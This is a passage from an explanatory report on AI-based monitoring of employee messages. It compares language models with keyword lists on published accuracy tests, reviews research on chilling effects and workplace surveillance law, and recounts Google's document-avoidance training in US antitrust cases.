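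Looking inside the model doesn't settle why it raised a flag either. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, examined models that look for misconduct in simulated logs of workplace activity, not in messages. The usual explanation for a flag in such a system is a few internal patterns that are more active on days of misconduct. When Angdembay removed five of these patterns, the model got worse at predicting what workers did, but no more so on days of misconduct than on matched normal days, so the patterns weren't specific to misconduct. A reviewer is better off treating a stated reason as a pointer to the part of the conversation worth reading.

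### What the tests measured

Four sets of tests from 2026 report precision and recall, and none of them used live staff messages.

In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) asked three models which of 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts contained coded language. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) did the same with Chinese reviews on Google Maps, where some customers hide complaints in wording that sounds harmless. The title comes from one such review, which uses the Chinese words for "newspaper eat" to mean "not tasty" because the two sound alike when "not tasty" is said quickly.

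The other two studies are closer to office work. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, re-analysed a test in which a generative AI tool searched 45,004 opioid industry documents for those relevant to a legal case. *ReguSim* (2026) gave models trading records and asked them to spot manipulation such as spoofing.

| Material | System | Precision | Recall |
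|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | GPT-5.4 | 85% | 84% |
| Social media posts | Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 83% |
| Social media posts | Older text classifier | 68% | 68% |
| Chinese reviews | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 92% |
| Chinese reviews | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77% | 79% |
| Chinese reviews | Llama 3.1, a small model | 35% | 68% |
| Company documents | Relativity's aiR | 29% | 88% |
| Trading records | Claude Fable | 75% | 75% |
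| Trading records | Kimi | 60% | 92% |

The rows can't be compared closely. For example, the social media figures average the scores for coded and plain posts, while the review figures cover only coded reviews. Differences within each type of material are still informative. In the first test, the newest models did much better than an older classifier that learns from word frequencies.

The model's instructions also affected its accuracy. GPT-5.4 classified 78.5% of the posts correctly without any description of how people encode meanings. A list of eleven ways people do this raised accuracy to 84.3%, but one of the older, narrower lists lowered it to 76.6%. An employer whose policy describes only some forms of bribery may therefore get less accurate results than one that simply asks the model about bribery.

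Finding the coded phrase was harder than noticing that a post had one. Even with the best instructions, GPT-5.4 located only 62% of the phrases. A reviewer may well dismiss a correct alert if it points to the wrong words.

Cormack and Grossman showed that the document test had compared generative AI unfairly with an older machine-learning process. The law firm Redgrave had reported that the AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents and the older process 64%, but a document counted for the older process only if junior lawyers had approved it too. When both needed the lawyers' approval, the AI tool found 59.5% and the older process 64%. When neither needed it, the AI tool found 88% and the older process 97%, although the older process would then have been very expensive to run. Another older method, trained on 2,000 of the lawyers' decisions, did about as well as the AI tool and took seconds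 to train.

However, a firm using the older method to detect misconduct would have trouble finding examples. About 7% of the documents in that test were relevant, so 2,000 of them included around 146 relevant ones. If only 20 messages in a million matter, as in the invented firm, a random sample of 2,000 will probably contain none. A language model can start from a written policy instead, which is probably its biggest practical advantage over older classifiers.

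Language models have that advantage only when the material is language. On the trading records, a simple statistical model scored 89% on a measure that combines precision and recall, while the best language model scored 71% and a rule-based detector scored 70%.

The document test also shows that human reviewers, the fourth step, often disagree. Junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents the lawyers had accepted. Cormack and Grossman don't conclude that either was careless, since professional reviewers disagree about as much in other studies. When the tool counted only documents it rated clearly relevant, it agreed with the expert more often than the lawyers did. Precision and recall always depend on whose judgement counts as correct, and two compliance reviewers may disagree about what counts as bullying.

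### What vendors report

Global Relay writes that a properly aligned model can improve precision and recall together, and SteelEye's *The Future of Lexicon Surveillance* says that language models "excel" at spotting sarcasm and coded language, but neither gives a figure.

A-Team Insight's *New White Paper* reports that one financial firm cut its alerts by 98%, from about 900,000 to 16,000, by tuning a language model. The finding comes from interviews at 16 firms that the vendor Saifr paid for, and it doesn't measure recall. If 1% of the original alerts were correct, 9,000 were worth keeping, and the remaining 16,000 could include all of them or hardly any. Several interviewees doubted vendors' claims, and one said "the jury's still out" on whether the tools solve the problem.

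What a model can catch also depends on whether it ranks the lexicon's alerts or reads the messages itself, a distinction SteelEye draws. Ranking is cheaper and easier to explain to a regulator, but the model never receives messages the lexicon didn't flag. In the invented firm, where the lexicon caught 12 of the 20 messages that mattered, even a perfect ranking model would miss the other eight. Only a model that reads everything itself can catch the message about the holiday fund.

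### The invented firm with a model

Suppose the invented firm uses a language model to read all 1,000,000 messages each day, looking for the same five topics. It catches 16 of the 20 messages that matter and raises 150 false alerts. Recall is 80%, and precision is 16 out of 166, or about 10%. An innocent employee is flagged about four times a year on average, compared with once a week under the lexicon. Twenty reviewers would each have about eight alerts to read each day.

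This leaves the firm with spare reviewers and a model that can monitor a new topic once someone writes a paragraph describing it. Each topic produces about 30 false alerts a day. At the same rate, expanding from five topics to fifty would produce about 1,500 a day. The table assumes that the 45 new topics add another 20 messages that matter.

| Invented firm with a model, one day | 5 topics | 50 topics |
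|---|---|---|
| Messages that matter | 20 | 40 |
| Messages caught | 16 | 32 |
| False alerts | 150 | 1,500 |
| Precision | 9.6% | 2.1% |
| Working days between false alerts, per employee | 67 | 7 |

With fifty topics, the model flags innocent staff almost as often as the lexicon did. Precision falls too, because firms usually start with the topics where they expect the most trouble, and later topics turn up less of it. Similar topics would overlap, so the number of innocent staff flagged might rise less than tenfold. Fifty topics isn't unrealistic, though, since Global Relay advertises a product that covers more than 130 risk indicators.

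The assumption of 150 false alerts is also generous. It means one for every 6,700 innocent messages, and published tests show much higher rates. Wan and colleagues' full collection has 900 coded reviews and 6,844 ordinary ones. On that collection, DeepSeek's scores would mean 711 correct flags and about 212 false ones, or one false flag for every 32 ordinary reviews. That is about 200 times the invented model's rate. The collection includes many lookalikes that the researchers had searched for, which are harder to classify than typical reviews, and a firm can make its model more cautious if it accepts lower recall. Still, an employer should measure this rate on its own messages before relying on anyone else's estimate.

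When coded language is rare, a model's precision falls, just as a lexicon's does. Among 5,391 restaurant reviews that Wan and colleagues collected without searching for coded language, only 19 (0.35%) contained any. If DeepSeek's error rates stayed the same, it would catch 15 of the 19 and wrongly flag about 166 others, and its precision would fall from 77% to about 8%.

Cormack and Grossman offer some encouragement from an earlier competition on 569,034 emails. Typically only 0.6% were relevant, but the best older methods still reached a precision of 67% to 88%. Misconduct in the invented firm is 300 times rarer, however. With the recall achieved in the competition, a precision of 67% works out to about one false alert for every 400 irrelevant emails. At that rate, a firm that sends a million messages a day would get 2,500 false alerts a day.

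### Private meanings and jokes

Coded language on social media has to be learnable, because the writer wants strangers to understand it. If someone replaces a word with one that sounds the same, a reader or a model can work out the original. But two colleagues can agree in person to call a client "Gerald", and a model can't recover the client's name from a message about Gerald, however well it handles language. With the trading records, it might detect that Gerald comes up only before large trades. Tests on public posts therefore probably overstate how well models would handle the code names that currency dealers used.

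Irony causes false alarms. An analyst whose figures are late writes "I'll just make the numbers up, shall I?" and a colleague replies "Obviously". Taken literally, this exchange is an agreement to falsify a report. The rest of the conversation may show that they were joking, which gives a model that reads all of it an advantage over one that reads a line at a time. But if the joke began in person at lunch, the messages won't include that context.

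Some employers outside finance now use sentiment analysis to score the tone of Slack messages and emails. Keyia Burton of the research firm Gartner told Green (2026), in *Employee listening*, that it can detect a drop in a team's tone but can't show whether workload, a manager or a reorganisation caused it. Burton advises employers to ask staff directly as well.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

An average of one false alert per person every 67 working days can hide large differences. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 staff write in a second language, and the model misreads them four times as often as everyone else. With the same 150 false alerts a day, each of them would trigger one about every 22 working days, and each of their colleagues about every 87.

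The fourfold difference is invented, but there are reasons to expect some difference. Wan and colleagues' two annotators agreed almost perfectly on which reviews contained code, and their few disagreements were mostly over dialect. One phrase that looked like code turned out to be a Beijing expression for pulling strings. If careful readers of Chinese can mistake a regional phrase for code, a model probably can too, and an employee who writes the way people talk in their home region would look secretive.

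1LoD heard from firms whose systems worked poorly when staff switched languages mid-conversation, and whose translations lost the writer's intent. At one bank, monitoring of Hindi typed on English keyboards "just didn't work" until the bank modelled it separately. 1LoD gives no error rates by language, so it isn't clear whether these staff received more false alerts or had more messages missed. More false alerts would be unfair to them, and more missed messages would be unfair to others. Language coverage has widened, though. In 2024, 46% of firms monitored five or fewer languages, and 26% do now.

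Information about the sender can also skew a verdict. The models that Angdembay audited scored each day by how badly they had predicted its record, which included profile details such as the worker's role and simulated personality scores. Some workers therefore looked suspicious because their profiles were unusual. When Angdembay left the profile out of the score, the chance that a worker's day of misconduct scored higher than one of their normal days rose from 68% to 85% (guessing would give 50%). Even then, attaching another worker's profile to identical behaviour changed the score.

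This was a simulation of activity logs, but vendors offer something similar for messages. SteelEye describes software that scores alerts partly on the participants' roles and past behaviour. One bank in the 1LoD survey gives individuals risk scores based on their trading, messages, personnel records and previous incidents on their desk, and says the scores have helped it find abuse it would otherwise have missed. But 93% of banks don't use analysis of traders' behaviour to filter alerts, and many surveillance heads told 1LoD they consider such profiling unethical.

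### How far firms have got

In 1LoD's 2026 survey, 8% of firms had fully embedded AI in their monitoring of messages and 9% in their monitoring of recorded calls. Each figure is only about two firms, so the difference from zero is small. Global Relay's *Surveillance at a crossroads* reports that none of the firms had fully embedded AI in their monitoring, which is true of trade surveillance and of systems that combine trades with messages, but not of message or call monitoring.

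Firms piloting AI are also some way from using it daily. About 70% of firms were piloting or deploying AI for messages, but only 26% told 1LoD that their systems had AI-enhanced message surveillance, and about two-thirds said they wanted it. More than half still ran over 1,000 lexicons, though the share with fewer than 250 had risen from 23% to 37% in two years.

The main obstacle seems to be proving that the model works. In the 1LoD survey, 37% of firms named validating complex language models among their biggest problems in managing model risk. A bank can test a lexicon rule and show a regulator why it fired, because the rule gives the same result every time, whereas a language model may give different answers to the same question. Paul (2026), in *AI in communications Surveillance*, describes a June meeting at which about forty compliance leaders discussed this problem with the FCA's director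 of market oversight. Some firms were running AI that neither they nor the vendor could fully explain. Paul concluded that firms lack confidence more than they lack capable technology. Paul works for VoxSmart, the vendor that hosted the meeting, and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the 1LoD answers on validation partly support it.

The FCA uses AI too. Its director told the meeting that AI-assisted sorting had cut the time to review a suspicious transaction report from about three days to three hours.

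One firm told 1LoD that better technology can mean more alerts to review, because it finds problems that the lexicon missed. Some vendors now offer AI agents that do the first-level review, and 1LoD reports that some banks, mostly mid-sized ones, are adopting them. The head of trade surveillance at a large US investment bank rejected handing that review to a vendor as "a loss of control of a core process". With these agents, one model can raise an alert and another can close it before any person has read the message.

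## Whether people speak more or less freely when a model reads for meaning

Suppose a hospital replaces its keyword list with a language model and tells its nurses. A nurse who has been avoiding "understaffed" might conclude that the word is now safe, because the model can tell a complaint about staffing from a breach of the rules. Or the nurse might conclude that no word is safe, because the model will also understand what "busy shift" means. Here, "relief" means the argument that staff will write more plainly, and "deepening" means the argument that they will hold back more.

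### The argument for relief

The argument has four steps:

1. Language models raise fewer false alerts than word lists.
2. Staff know this and believe it.
3. They therefore worry less that innocent talk will get them into trouble.
4. They write more plainly.

False alerts fall if the employer keeps monitoring the same topics, but in the invented firm most of that reduction disappeared once the model covered fifty topics. How much relief employees get therefore depends partly on whether the employer limits the topics it monitors.

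Staff have almost no way to notice that a model raises fewer false alerts, because they rarely hear about false alerts on their own messages. They have to rely on their employer to tell them, and the employer would claim an improvement whether or not there was one.

Staff would also have to believe that software can follow context. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reviews research suggesting that people tend to think algorithms judge behaviour out of context, while overestimating how well other people understand their intentions. One student, afraid that exam software would misread ordinary movements, described trying "to become like a mannequin". Most of that research predates public chatbots, and people who talk to one every day may think software understands more.

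Even staff who believe the model is accurate may not relax. *Feeling watched* (Zhang, 2026) reports a survey of 685 British adults who looked up Google's advertising profile of them. Those who found the profile more accurate also felt more watched, and those who felt more watched were more likely to plan to change their settings. But finding the profile accurate was also directly linked to leaving the settings alone, perhaps because it made people trust Google to do its job well. The two links cancelled out, so people who found their profiles more accurate were no more likely overall to plan a change. This was a single survey about advertising, where a wrong guess doesn't put anyone's job at risk. It suggests that being understood can feel like being watched without making people more guarded.

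An employee may also doubt that the employer will use the model only to look for misconduct. Twenty-six Meta employees allege that the company scored their productivity partly from their messages and email, and used the scores to choose whom to dismiss in its 2026 layoffs, according to Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026). A federal judge declined to halt the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case. A worker elsewhere who finds the allegations credible will not be much reassured by a promise that the model flags only bribery.

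### The argument for deepening

The argument for deepening starts from four things a model changes:

- No wording is safe, because the model judges what a message means.
- The employer can monitor more messages and more topics.
- The employer can search old messages again with new questions.
- The model infers moods and intentions as well as facts.

From these it concludes that people will hold back more.

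A model that reads for meaning can interpret some indirect wording, but not a private code name such as "Gerald". Honest staff lose the most cover because they tend to rely on softer phrases that a sympathetic reader, and now a model, can understand.

Monitoring has also widened to cover more topics. The Peak's *AI may be spying on your work chats* relays a CNBC report on Aware, a tool that analyses staff chats for workers' feelings, bullying and breaches of policy. Walmart, Starbucks and Nestlé use it, and its maker says it has collected 6.5 billion messages from more than 3 million employees, or roughly 2,000 each. But an employer can monitor more topics without monitoring opinions. If it adds insider dealing and data theft to its list, for example, an honest nurse has no new reason to worry.

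Employers could always search their archives, but they had to guess which words people had used. A model lets a manager ask who had doubts about a merger two years ago, and it may find people who never used the word "merger". Someone writing a message then has to worry about whatever the employer may want to know in future. If there is a 2% chance each year that a new search gets the writer into trouble, the chance over five years is almost 10%, more than the 6% that made plain words a bad choice in the original choice model. It is unclear whether staff think that far ahead.

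Vendors openly advertise that they can read moods. Benjamin Granger of Qualtrics told *Human Resources Director* that language models can show how people feel about an issue, how strongly, and what they intend. Granger has a commercial reason to be optimistic, but a model that misreads moods could still frighten people who believe it is accurate.

The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, but the ban does not cover written text. It has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret it as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour. A call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines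 on prohibited AI practices*. Human Resources Director's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the ban also covers keystrokes. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) gives software that judges the tone of an article as an example of what falls outside the ban.

So this ban stops an employer from inferring anger from how someone types, but not from what they typed. The guidelines don't bind courts, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes, so a judge could still draw the line elsewhere.

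There is little direct evidence that people hold back more when a model reads for meaning. AI Now Institute's *Your boss's AI may already be reading your Slack messages* quotes the institute's director, Amba Kak, who sees "a chilling effect on what people are saying in the workplace". This is her opinion of message monitoring in general, and she doesn't compare models with word lists.

### What the employer punishes

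Both arguments fit into the choice model from earlier, with the loss from trouble again set at 200. With a language model, the result depends on what staff think the employer will punish. If they trust that only misconduct leads to trouble, the risk of plain words might fall from 6% to 1%. If they think the employer also punishes unwelcome but lawful views, plain words might carry a risk of 8% and coded language 6%, because the model understands both. The risk of using another channel stays at 0.5%, but might rise to 4% if the employer monitors it too. All these figures are invented. The last column shows how small the loss from trouble must be for plain words to be the best choice.

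| What the employee expects | Plain words | Coded language | Another channel | Silence | Plain words best if loss is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | −2 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 60 |
| Model, only misconduct punished | 8 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Model, unwelcome views punished | −6 | −5 | 4 | 0 | 67 |
| Same, other channel monitored too | −6 | −5 | −3 | 0 | 125 |

The software could be identical in the last three rows. The employee writes plainly in the second row, phones in the third, and says nothing in the fourth.

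The staff also split in the fourth row, where coded language and the other channel are no longer the best choice for anyone. People with less than 125 to lose write plainly, and everyone else stays silent. An employee with 100 to lose used code under the word list but now writes plainly, because code has become almost as risky. An employee with 200 to lose also used code but now says nothing. The chilling effect can therefore ease for some employees and deepen for others in the same firm. A manager near retirement might become blunter while a contractor on a work visa goes quiet, and a count of plain messages across the firm could hide both changes.

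Few employees can be sure whether their employer cares only about misconduct or also about unwelcome views. If the phone is still unmonitored and the loss is 200, plain words score 8 when the employee is certain that only misconduct matters and −6 when the employee is certain that unwelcome views matter too. The phone scores 4, so it becomes the better choice once the employee sees more than about a 29% chance that unwelcome views matter. An employee who puts that chance at one in three will phone, even though the employer is probably harmless.

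### Software and people as monitors

Schlund and Zitek ran four experiments comparing monitoring by software with monitoring by people. Each pair of figures below gives the software result first, and the scales run from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Sense of autonomy | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering both kinds of monitoring | 107 | 2.81 / 3.32 | Wish to resist: 3.54 / 2.93 |
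| Thinking of ideas on Zoom | 157 | Not measured | Criticised monitoring: 30.9% / 6.6%; ideas: 6.07 / 8.37 |
| Same task, more closely matched | 117 | 3.91 / 4.61 | Criticised monitoring: 11.7% / 0%; ideas: 6.18 / 7.74 |
| Imagined sales job, calls evaluated | 422 | 2.49 / 2.85 | Wish to quit: 5.20 / 4.92 |
| Imagined sales job, calls used for feedback | 392 | 3.18 / 3.03 | Wish to quit: 4.34 / 4.55 |

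The last two rows are halves of one experiment with 814 people.

In the memory experiment, Americans who had experienced both kinds of monitoring described one occasion of each. They felt less free under software, and more inclined to criticise the monitoring, avoid it, try to game it or find an organisation without it. Avoiding and gaming are similar to channel shift and coded language, but Schlund and Zitek combined all four answers into one score. The remembered occasions probably also differed in ways other than the type of monitoring.

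The Zoom experiments observed behaviour directly. Students worked in groups on themes for an amusement park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them. The feed was just a Zoom account the researchers had created. After three minutes, the monitor told the students they weren't coming up with enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes inventing attractions alone. Students under the supposed AI invented 27% fewer and were almost five times as likely to criticise the monitoring.

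That comparison was flawed because the AI account stayed in the meeting and sent a written message, while the assistant came and went and spoke aloud. When Schlund and Zitek removed these differences in the next experiment, the shortfall in ideas shrank to 20% and the gap in criticism fell from 24 percentage points to 12, so some of the original effect may have come from the set-up. The remaining gap in criticism is the difference between seven students out of 60 and none out of 57.

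The data don't support self-censorship as the reason students offered fewer ideas. Their sense of autonomy helped to explain their criticism but not the drop in ideas, and they took no risk by proposing an amusement park attraction. Schlund and Zitek suggest that students may have felt uneasy or had trouble concentrating under the AI.

In the largest experiment, people imagined selling by phone for a company that analysed a sample of their calls. When the purpose was to evaluate them, they felt less free if software did the analysis than if a person did. They were also slightly more inclined to quit, though that difference could be chance. When the purpose was to help them develop, the gap disappeared. The purpose mattered more than whether software or a person did the analysis. Under software, the wish to quit was 0.86 points lower when the analysis was meant to help than when it was meant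 to evaluate, three times the 0.28-point gap between software and a person.

An employer looking for misconduct can't easily use that result. Schlund and Zitek point out that software for detecting unethical behaviour would be hard to present as a way of developing staff. They also warn of a backlash if an employer promises help and then uses the results to evaluate people.

### Why other experiments found the opposite

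Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, ran five experiments with 3,499 people and found that they accepted tracking more readily when software did it alone. In one, 117 students chose between two versions of an app that tracked them during a practice test and offered the same feedback. An algorithm ran one version and a human analyst ran the other, and 79% chose the algorithm. In another, 215 business students compared job offers from two companies that made staff wear badges recording their conversations. They rated their likelihood of accepting at 3.54 out of 7 if software analysed the data and 2.66 if a person did. They expected to worry less about what others thought of them if software analysed the data, and so to feel freer.

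Higher acceptance here mostly means less dislike. Except for the app, average willingness to accept tracking was below the midpoint of the scale, whether software or a person did it. In a fourth experiment, 47% of people liked an imagined job with software tracking, compared with about 41% for tracking by a person and 82% for no tracking.

The purpose of the monitoring can't fully explain why the two papers differ. The software in Raveendhran and Fast's experiments mostly gave helpful feedback, but in one experiment they told half of the 1,101 participants that the company would use the data for personnel decisions. Those people still preferred software, by 2.91 to 2.59.

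A more likely explanation is that people fear being judged by a person and, separately, being misunderstood by a machine. Raveendhran and Fast told participants in several experiments that no human would see the data, which removes the first fear, although somebody presumably had to make the personnel decisions. Schlund and Zitek gave no such assurance, and software had just judged their Zoom students harshly. One student complained that people were trying to think of ideas when "the AI monitor went off". Neither paper tested this explanation directly, but it fits both sets of results.

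A language model that monitors messages at a bank could raise both the fear of being misunderstood and the fear of the reviewer, because it interprets what people mean and then passes alerts to a reviewer. Raveendhran and Fast leave such combinations for future research, but suggest that people may resist more if a supervisor eventually sees the data. A word list also passes its alerts to a reviewer, and it captures far less of what people mean. Replacing it with a model should therefore ease the fear of being misunderstood, provided staff trust the model, but leave the fear of the reviewer unchanged. It could even increase that fear if the model passes on opinions the word list would have missed.

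### The cost of being understood

van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, looked at the fear of misunderstanding among 435 Europeans who did paid tasks through online platforms. They surveyed these workers three times. Workers who perceived more surveillance by algorithms trusted the platforms less, thought them less fair and worried more about privacy. These attitudes in turn shaped whether workers intended to comply, change their behaviour or resist.

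The researchers also asked about decontextualisation, which means judging what someone does without regard to the circumstances. Where workers perceived more of it, surveillance did more damage to trust and fairness but less to privacy, possibly because a system that misses the context reveals less about the person.

If that is right, a model that follows context would repair some trust but also make people feel more exposed. Zhang's finding that accurate profiles made Google users feel more watched is consistent with this. But this is a long extrapolation, because workers on these platforms usually have no manager or colleagues to write to, and the researchers compared workers' perceptions, not different kinds of software.

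*Watched but not seen* (Jansen et al., 2025), a survey of 3,089 Dutch employees, found that those with more electronic monitoring felt less recognised at work, while monitoring by supervisors or colleagues had no such link. A model that identified when a nurse calmed a frightened patient might help the nurse feel more recognised than a camera that records only the nurse's breaks. But an employer would have to set the model up to look for good work, which a misconduct monitor does not do.

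None of these studies measures candour in staff messages or compares a language model with a word list. They measure autonomy, acceptance, trust, complaints and wishes to quit, and the closest measure to speech is a count of ideas for an amusement park. A direct test could give participants in a simulated company a plan containing a serious mistake by their manager. The researchers would tell one group that a word list reads their messages, another that a language model does, and a third that nobody does, with the same human reviewer behind both monitors. Suppose 60 in 100 pointed out the mistake in writing when nobody was reading, and 40 did so under the word list. If 50 did so under the model, that would support the view that reading for meaning eases the chilling effect. If only 30 did, that would support the view that it deepens the effect. Varying what the company punishes would then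 show whether the choice model is right about the cause.

### Telling staff about the model

Several laws require employers to tell staff that they monitor messages. New York's, in force since May 2022, requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring, obtain their acknowledgement and post the notice where staff can see it. Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to tell people why they collect their data. The AI Act will also require employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, but this requirement doesn't apply yet.

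Under European human rights law, advance notice to employees is one test of fair monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company dismissed an engineer after reading his private messages on a work account. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they never established whether the company had warned him in advance.

Telling staff that they may be monitored can itself chill speech, probably most when the notice is vague. New York requires employers to warn staff that any email or phone call may be monitored at any time, by any lawful means. An employer can comply without revealing whether it uses a word list or a language model, what it looks for, or what happens after an alert. A nurse who reads such a notice can't tell what might be flagged, and may avoid the word "understaffed" for years as a result.

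A more detailed notice could do better by telling staff which conduct leads to discipline, who reads the alerts, how many alerts end in action and how long the employer keeps messages. Dishonest staff could use these details too, since a trader who knows that the bank monitors five topics can guess that a sixth is safe. But most of the details concern consequences, and are more useful to a nurse deciding whether to report a shortage than to a trader hiding a fraud.

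Secret monitoring avoids the immediate chill, but it doesn't deter misconduct and rarely stays secret. The first employee who has to explain a private joke to a reviewer will tell others, and they will wonder what else the employer has read. Granger told *Human Resources Director* that an employer that listens without explaining what it does with the results will lose trust at once and need years to rebuild it. In the choice model, such a discovery could easily push an employee's estimate of the chance that the employer is harsh past 29%. A truthful announcement that only misconduct matters would then come too late, because it reduces the chill only if staff believe it.

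Even an honest notice can go out of date. If it lists five monitored topics, it becomes false when the employer adds a sixth, which takes one paragraph of instructions to a language model.

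## What monitoring does to honesty inside an organization

Organizational honesty is how closely what staff write and report matches what they know and believe. It differs from compliance, which is whether they follow the rules. Nurses on a ward that breaks no rules may still write "busy shift" when they mean "understaffed", so their managers never learn about the shortage. The currency dealers whose chats led to fines in 2014 were quite open with each other while they broke the rules.

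An archive with nothing incriminating in it may therefore belong to people who behave well or to people who write carefully. If five of a company's 100 branches take kickbacks and careless messages expose four of them, 96 branches have clean archives, and one of those (about 1%) is corrupt. Once staff learn which words to avoid, perhaps only one corrupt branch is exposed. Then 99 branches have clean archives, and four of those (about 4%) are corrupt. There are as many kickbacks as before, but a clean archive is weaker evidence of good conduct.

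Keeping records can also change the work itself. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 professionals about the records that organisations keep on their algorithmic systems, and found that some employees resisted the new practices. They define "accountability capture" as an organisation rearranging its work to produce the records that somebody wants to see. The survey was not about email, but Google's staff changed how they used email and chat for the opposite purpose, to leave fewer records that a court might want.

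### How Google taught its staff to write

In October 2020 the US Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google for illegally monopolising internet search. In an American lawsuit each side must hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery, so a frank email can become evidence. In a 2008 memo Kent Walker, then a Google lawyer and now its president of global affairs, warned staff that "anything you write can become subject to review in legal discovery" and that outsiders might take it out of context. The memo, which appears in the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Closing Statement*, also made "off the record" the default setting for staff chats.

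Google also taught staff which words to avoid. In training materials The Markup obtained in 2020, it told new employees not to write "crush", "kill" or "block" about competitors, warned them about "market" and "network effects", and advised them to assume that every document would become public. The advice also covered "market share", "dominance" and metaphors from war or sport, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback'*. Staff passed the advice on, with one writing, "Let's not talk about markets and market share via email".

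That email is among the exhibits in the Department of Justice's *Memorandum in Support of the United States' Motion for Sanctions Against Google* (2023), which is mainly about chats. Google deleted one-to-one chats after 24 hours unless someone turned history on, in which case it generally kept the messages for 30 days to 18 months. In one training exercise, two employees are working on a new product that has just crashed for the 14th time. One of them drafts an email to their team lead headed "This Thing Will Never Work", and the trainee must choose what to advise. The feedback on the option of chatting off the record instead was "Better than sending the email, but not without risk", because the team lead could save a copy of the chat.

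Some of this is good sense, since few people are glad they sent an angry email at 11 at night. But the draft also contains news the company needs, which is that a product has failed 14 times and the people working on it think it can't be fixed. Google's feedback ranked a message that disappears the next day above one an engineer could look up a year later.

The third practice relied on attorney-client privilege, which protects a client's request for legal advice from discovery in American courts. According to the Department of Justice's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion to Sanction Google* (2022), from 2015 at the latest Google taught new staff to copy a lawyer into any sensitive email, add a privilege label and ask for advice, a practice it called "Communicate with Care". In 2019 a product manager sent two supervisors an update on talks with the phone maker LG, and put "Kate –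 please advise as needed" at the top for an in-house lawyer, who never replied. One vice president copied in a lawyer because the email would contain "trigger words". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, testified that he sometimes asked for legal advice when he actually wanted confidentiality.

The government searched Google's documents for stock phrases such as "please advise" near the first names of five lawyers, and found 9,329 matches. Google's outside lawyers withheld tens of thousands of documents as privileged, then released them after the government objected.

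### Google's defence and the rulings

Google called its training on word choice "completely standard" for a large company, and a spokesperson told The Markup that it had used the materials for well over a decade. This defense has some merit, because "market" has a technical meaning in competition law, and an engineer who boasts about owning a market may make a legal claim by accident.

Google argued that the government had complained about the chats too late, that the company had taken reasonable steps to keep documents, and that it had never meant to deprive anyone of evidence, according to *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Search)*, a digest of the filings. Pandu Nayak, a vice president of search, testified that he turned chat history off to follow company policy. A lawyer's failure to reply also doesn't prove that a request for advice was fake. When the court asked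 for a random sample of 210 emails that lawyers had never answered, Google dropped its privilege claim on only 26 of them.

The defence is weakest on what Google did once it expected a lawsuit. In November 2019 Google told the government that it had suspended automatic deletion for staff whose documents mattered to the investigation. But it kept deleting their chats after 24 hours, unless they turned history on themselves, until February 2023, when the government was about to ask the court for sanctions.

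Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally kept its monopoly in search. He was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid a paper trail. Earlier antitrust cases had turned up messages in which companies openly discussed hurting their rivals. Mehta was not surprised that this case had so few, because Google had "trained its employees, rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence".

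Judge Mehta imposed no sanction. The government had asked him to presume that the deleted chats were unfavourable to Google, but he could find the company liable without that presumption. He warned that Google "may not be so lucky in the next one".

Mehta inferred the link between the training and the missing messages, and nobody can check it because the chats no longer exist. Google's staff may have had fewer damning thoughts than Microsoft's. But the training named the words, and employees told each other to avoid them, so the inference is a good one.

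Other judges have reached similar views and different outcomes:

- Judge James Donato, in a case over Google's app store that a jury decided in 2023, let the jurors assume that the lost chats would have hurt Google. The order called this "a reasonable and proportionate remedy", as quoted in *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*. The jury found against Google.
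- Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising market. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Key Excerpts*, quotes Brinkema's view that Google's "systemic disregard" of the rules on evidence "may well be sanctionable". Like Mehta, Brinkema found Google liable on the remaining evidence and imposed no sanction.
- In a Texas case about the same market, Google argued in January 2025 that a request for sanctions over its old chat policy came too late, according to Perlman (2025), in *Google Says Sanctions Bid In Texas Ad Tech Case Too Late*.

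In September 2026 Brinkema ordered Google to connect its advertising products with those of rivals but did not break the company up. Mehta hadn't broken it up either. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) considers this far too mild. Vaheesan works for an institute that filed briefs supporting the government.

Google lost these cases despite its employees' careful writing because contracts and market data were still available as evidence. Brinkema found that the advertising business benefited from "network effects", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*, even though training had made staff wary of using that phrase. A company's misconduct is harder to prove when the only evidence would have been what people wrote.

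### What carries over to monitored staff

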